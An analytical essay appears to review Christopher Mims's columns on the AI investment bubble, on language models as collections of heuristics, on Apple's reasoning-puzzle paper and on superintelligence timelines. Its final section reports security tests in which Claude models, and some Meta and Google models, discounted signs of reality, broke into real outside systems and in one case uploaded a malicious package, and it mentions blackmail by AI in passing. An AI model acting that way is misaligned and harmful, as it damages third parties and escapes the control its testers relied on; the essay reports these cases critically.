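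In a16z's *Why This Isn't the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026), an episode of Mims's podcast posted that February, he and his co-host Tim Higgins asked Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm a16z, whether AI was a bubble. Casado argued that WorldCom, a giant of the fiber boom, had $40 billion in debt, while today's technology giants have hundreds of billions of dollars on their balance sheets. He said share prices might fall without the whole system collapsing. This is a good reply to fears of a general crash, but it has little bearing on whether investors will get their money back, and a16z has itself invested heavily in AI. The argument also applies better to Microsoft than to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Mims had reported three months earlier that debt was paying for a growing share of the spending, even at Meta.

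Investors remain divided over whether AI is in a bubble. In a16z's *Gavin Baker and David George on Positional Strategy in AI*, Gavin Baker of Atreides Management said he did not believe it was. In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, an episode of Thompson's podcast Plain English, the investor Paul Kedrosky insisted that it was. Thompson had agreed with him the year before but was changing his mind because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding billions in revenue. At the end of 2026, Mims's comparison with fiber is still unproven. Investors who ignored his warning in 2024 have mostly done very well, at least on paper, but the industry has since committed far more money than it had by then.

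### What Mims says now

Mims's later columns distinguish more carefully between AI technology and the investment in it, a distinction he had made much more briefly in 2024. In the summer of 2025 he calculated how much data-center spending was adding to American economic growth. Fortune (2025) noted that the economist Torsten Slok published a similar finding weeks later. Slok found that data-center spending had contributed as much to growth as consumer spending in the first half of the year. Around November 1, Mims devoted a column to small models, which are cheaper to run than the largest ones. Two weeks later, in the column on data centers, he wrote that AI was "already dramatically transforming our lives and businesses" and advised readers to lower their expectations, or at least to allow more time.

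Mims's book *How to AI* treats AI as an assistant to workers. In an interview with Brady about the book, he said he wants AI to take over "toil", his word for work that people don't want to do. He gave the example of a sales team that uses AI to analyze its prospects and closes more deals without hiring anyone. He also said AI was making legal services cheaper, because lawyers now use it to draft documents as well as to do research, and that it had improved his own job by transcribing interviews while he walked outdoors. Brady's account of the interview includes no answer to critics of the 2024 column.

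These examples support Mims's view that AI makes existing workers more productive, but they don't rule out job losses. A company that can sell more without hiring may also be able to sell the same amount with fewer people. Mims acknowledged that some jobs, such as concept art in Hollywood, are already disappearing.

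## The claim that AI models barely think

In his April 2025 column on how AI "thinks", Mims argued that AI models simulate intelligence by learning an enormous number of rules of thumb. Seven weeks later, in *Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon*, he used a similar argument against executives promising superintelligence.

### Bags of heuristics

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but may not reflect how the thing it describes works. A world model is an internal picture of how something works, which a person or machine can use to predict the effects of a change. A driver who only knows to turn left at the church to reach the station is using a heuristic. A driver who can picture the streets has a world model, and can still get to the station when the road past the church is closed.

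Mims took the phrase "bag of heuristics" from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Her February 2025 essay, *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, discusses a small model that learned the board game Othello from 20 million sequences of legal moves. Nobody told the model there was a board, yet researchers could read the state of the squares from its internal activity with 99.5% accuracy. That looked like a world model until a group of students found that the network worked out what was on each square using many narrow rules, such as one that updates three particular squares when a player moves to A4 and the next two squares are occupied. Some of the rules contradicted each other, but together they nearly always gave the right answer. Mitchell pointed out that such a collection could not easily be adapted to a larger board.

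Mitchell was more tentative than Mims's headline, which begins "We Now Know". The students had called their explanation a conjecture. Mitchell thought people probably use a mix of heuristics and world models too, and guessed that they form abstract models because they can't memorize nearly as many specific rules as a machine can.

### The map of Manhattan

Mims's main example came from Keyon Vafa, an AI researcher at Harvard, who told him that "bag of heuristics" was exactly what he and his colleagues had been trying to describe. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used records of Manhattan taxi rides to generate millions of routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained models from scratch to predict the next direction, without giving them a map. One model was trained on shortest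 routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

The researchers then asked for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. Between 96% and 99% of the answers were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

To see what map these directions implied, Vafa and colleagues collected routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and had an algorithm draw the streets, adding a false one only when a route required it. The map from the random-walk model had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had more wrong with it than occasional errors. In Harvard Gazette's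 *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa complained that he got one map of Manhattan when he turned right and a completely different one when he turned left.

Mims wrote that performance plummeted when the team blocked just 1% of the roads. Vafa had described the test that way himself in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), saying that performance fell from nearly 100% to 67%. According to the paper, however, 1% was the chance at each turn that the researchers would overrule the model and send it another legal way. For the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when the forced turn was random, and to 66% when it was the legal turn the model had ranked lowest.

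The model's training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of its test routes would have included a forced turn. Roughly a third of the test routes failed, so a single unexpected turn was usually enough to ruin a route. Mims was right that a person would cope better with roadwork.

But the random-walk model lost nothing at that rate, and 97% of its routes were still valid when the researchers replaced half its turns with random legal ones. All three models produced chaotic maps, so a chaotic map alone can't explain why two of them failed and the third did not.

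Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a better explanation by looking inside the networks. In the random-walk model, they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the internal activity to encode a different intersection, the model usually chose the right move for that intersection, so it was using its map as well as storing it.

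The model sometimes lost track of its position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and when a trip has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for another. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at the other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

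The table shows Vafa and colleagues' results for random detours alongside the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably inside each model.

| Training routes | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% chance of detour per turn | Valid, 75% chance | Intersections readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17.1% |
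| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99.6% |

Vafa's criticism therefore holds for the two models trained only on efficient routes. Mims went further, writing that AIs "can't compress that knowledge into a mental model like a person can". One of the models in his main example had done something close to that, because its training routes went nearly everywhere. Mims could not have known about the internal map, which Beckmann and colleagues described seventeen months after his column, but Vafa's paper already included the detour results.

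These models were also trained only on street directions, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT either way. Vafa and colleagues had a more relevant result, which Mims didn't use. They gave commercial language models small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues would fit, and it scored only 21% on this test of consistency.

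### What readers objected to

Michael Dyer, who identified himself as a retired AI professor, gave the most detailed objection in the comments on Mims's April column. He wrote that heuristics are extremely important because they greatly speed up the search for solutions, and that a system that doesn't think "like us" isn't necessarily inferior. He added that a person's own mental map is a messy collection of remembered turns, lanes and exits. He also denied that a language model stores an endless list of rules, since training compresses what it takes in. He thought it risky to predict a plateau while researchers were exploring many architectures.

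Dyer's points about compression and the plateau have held up well. He was less convincing when he called the roadblock comparison unfair on the grounds that a driver is in the traffic and the AI isn't. A system with a good map should be able to find another route from wherever it is, and the random-walk model usually did.

Another reader, Sean Smith, argued that human thought is largely prediction too. He described it as Bayesian inference, in which a person estimates how likely something is and revises that estimate as evidence comes in. Someone who hears a noise upstairs at night may suspect an intruder, then remember that wood contracts as the house cools. Mims replied that today's language models "are not Bayesian" and might be more useful if they were. He said the brain is so capable because it combines many strategies, including simulation, model-building and, with a great deal of education,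 symbolic reasoning. To come close, he said, AI would have to do all of these and have an architecture orders of magnitude more efficient than today's.

This standard tests whether a machine resembles a brain, and a machine could fail it while solving problems that people can't. Another reader, Liam White, made the same point when he wrote that airplanes are useful because they don't fly the way birds do.

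David Labaree found the column persuasive and reposted it, adding that an AI unable to model how the world works is left "floundering around" among endless possible answers. That September, Quanta Magazine also reported that current generative AIs appear to learn collections of rules of thumb instead of models of the world.

### Apple's puzzles

Mims's June column, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *AI 'The Illusion of Thinking'*, centered on a new paper from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because the answers may have been in the models' training data. They instead tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

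In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and they almost never solved larger puzzles.

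In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 crossings. Their first illegal move could come as early as the fourth crossing. Their performance also collapsed on the other two puzzles, which involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

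More strangely, the models wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, even though they had plenty of room left. The models also failed at about the same point on the Tower of Hanoi when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the method for solving it.

Mims reported that reasoning models were "in some cases" worse than ordinary chatbots. This is true of the easiest puzzles, but he left out that the reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. He also wrote that a precocious child could solve the puzzles with a little instruction, but a child would have the disks to look at, while a model has to write out every move and fails if one is wrong. A solver that gets 99% of its moves right will finish a 31-move puzzle about 73% of the time and a 255-move puzzle about 8% of the time. Small errors adding up could therefore explain part of the collapse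 in the Tower of Hanoi, but not the one in River Crossing, which takes too few moves.

### The rebuttals and the replies

The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The paper objected that long answers run into limits on how much a model can write, and that models sometimes cut a solution short on purpose. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255, far below any limit. This is a good answer, because running out of space would leave the list of moves unfinished but can't explain an illegal move near the start.

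Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule, under which a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across safely. Apple's team had tested larger groups and counted the models' answers as failures. The team dropped those cases but pointed out that the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

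Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that the models had probably seen such programs in training, and compared the request to a student asking to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called his paper a joke full of errors and said he was surprised so many people took it seriously. Gary Marcus, whom Mims had quoted in support of Apple's paper, stressed this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, having already answered other critics in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Even so, some of the puzzles in Apple's paper were impossible to solve.

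Lawrence Chan, whom The Decoder also quotes, raised a more serious objection. He asked why anyone should judge a language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access. Apple's team tested models alone because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning. But Mims was writing about whether superintelligence was coming, and Chan is right that the whole system matters for that question. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* added that larger models had overcome many weaknesses that critics found in earlier ones, so one more paper of this kind should not change anyone's mind much.

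Mims's own column included a version of this view from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who told Mims he would not be surprised if the limitations were "overcome in practice in the near future". Admirers paid more attention to the rest of the column. One of them, Mind Matters, is hardly neutral, since its publisher is committed to what it calls "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism".

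### Do the models work differently from people?

They almost certainly do. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and the Othello and seating results suggest that they can be right nearly all the time without the tidy understanding a person would expect them to have.

It is less clear that Mims identified the right difference. He contrasted machines that use rules of thumb with people who use world models, but Mitchell and Dyer think people use rules of thumb too, and the Manhattan work shows that a network can learn a usable map. Henning Strandin, another reader of the April column, doubted the comparison on the grounds that nobody knows how people think either.

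### Does this keep them from hard reasoning?

Mims was wrong that AI models barely think. Within months of his June column, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC, the top university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

The results of 2026 are much stronger because they answer questions nobody had answered. In September, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*,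 September 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

A collection of shortcuts for familiar situations shouldn't be able to do original mathematics, so either the models have something better or a big enough collection can do more than expected. In both cases, Mims was wrong to infer what the models can't do from how they work. Mollick's prediction was better, and his words "in practice" were well chosen, because the prediction could be judged without settling what the models were doing inside.

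A narrower version of Mims's claim remains defensible, because Epoch AI's tests in late 2026 still found the models weaker at tasks with no clear right answer.

### Is superintelligence far off?

Mims never defined "anytime soon." Eighteen months after the column, nobody has built an AI that is better than people at everything, so he has not been proved wrong. Some of the predictions he mocked have also done badly. In April he cited Elon Musk's claim that AI would exceed human intelligence by 2026, listing it after Marvin Minsky's 1970 promise of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

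Forecasters now disagree widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a lower bar, AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. But that panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's proofs, and the AI Futures Project has long expected rapid progress. Mims may still be right about the date, but the reason he gave in June 2025, that reasoning models fail at hard problems, no longer supports it.

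### The danger of trusting AI too much

Mims ended the June column by warning that one of the biggest dangers of AI is that people overestimate it, rely on it more than is wise, and become vulnerable if it fails "when it matters most". Jorge Ortiz, an engineering professor at Rutgers, told him, as an example, that something like TurboTax is a safer choice than ChatGPT for doing taxes.

By March 2026 Mims was worried about AI that acts on its own. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying it would look foolish in retrospect to "give AI total control of my computer and therefore my entire life." Mims compared the people doing this to the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon, who once held up a picture of his Bored Ape, a digital collectible of a kind that was briefly very valuable.

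That summer, AI agents did cause serious trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

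These incidents support Mims's advice about trust, since the testers relied on barriers that weren't there and on models that did not stop when they should have. They fit his explanation less well, because although he had mentioned "opportunistic blackmail" in passing, he mainly expected harm from AI being less capable than its users believed. The Claude models did damage because they were good at breaking into computers, and readers who had concluded from the 2025 columns that AI barely thinks would have been less prepared for that. The incidents are weaker evidence for the March remark, because they happened in companies' tests, to models with unusual tasks. They are a good reason not to give an agent sole control of one's bank account and email, but they don't show that people who have done so will regret it.
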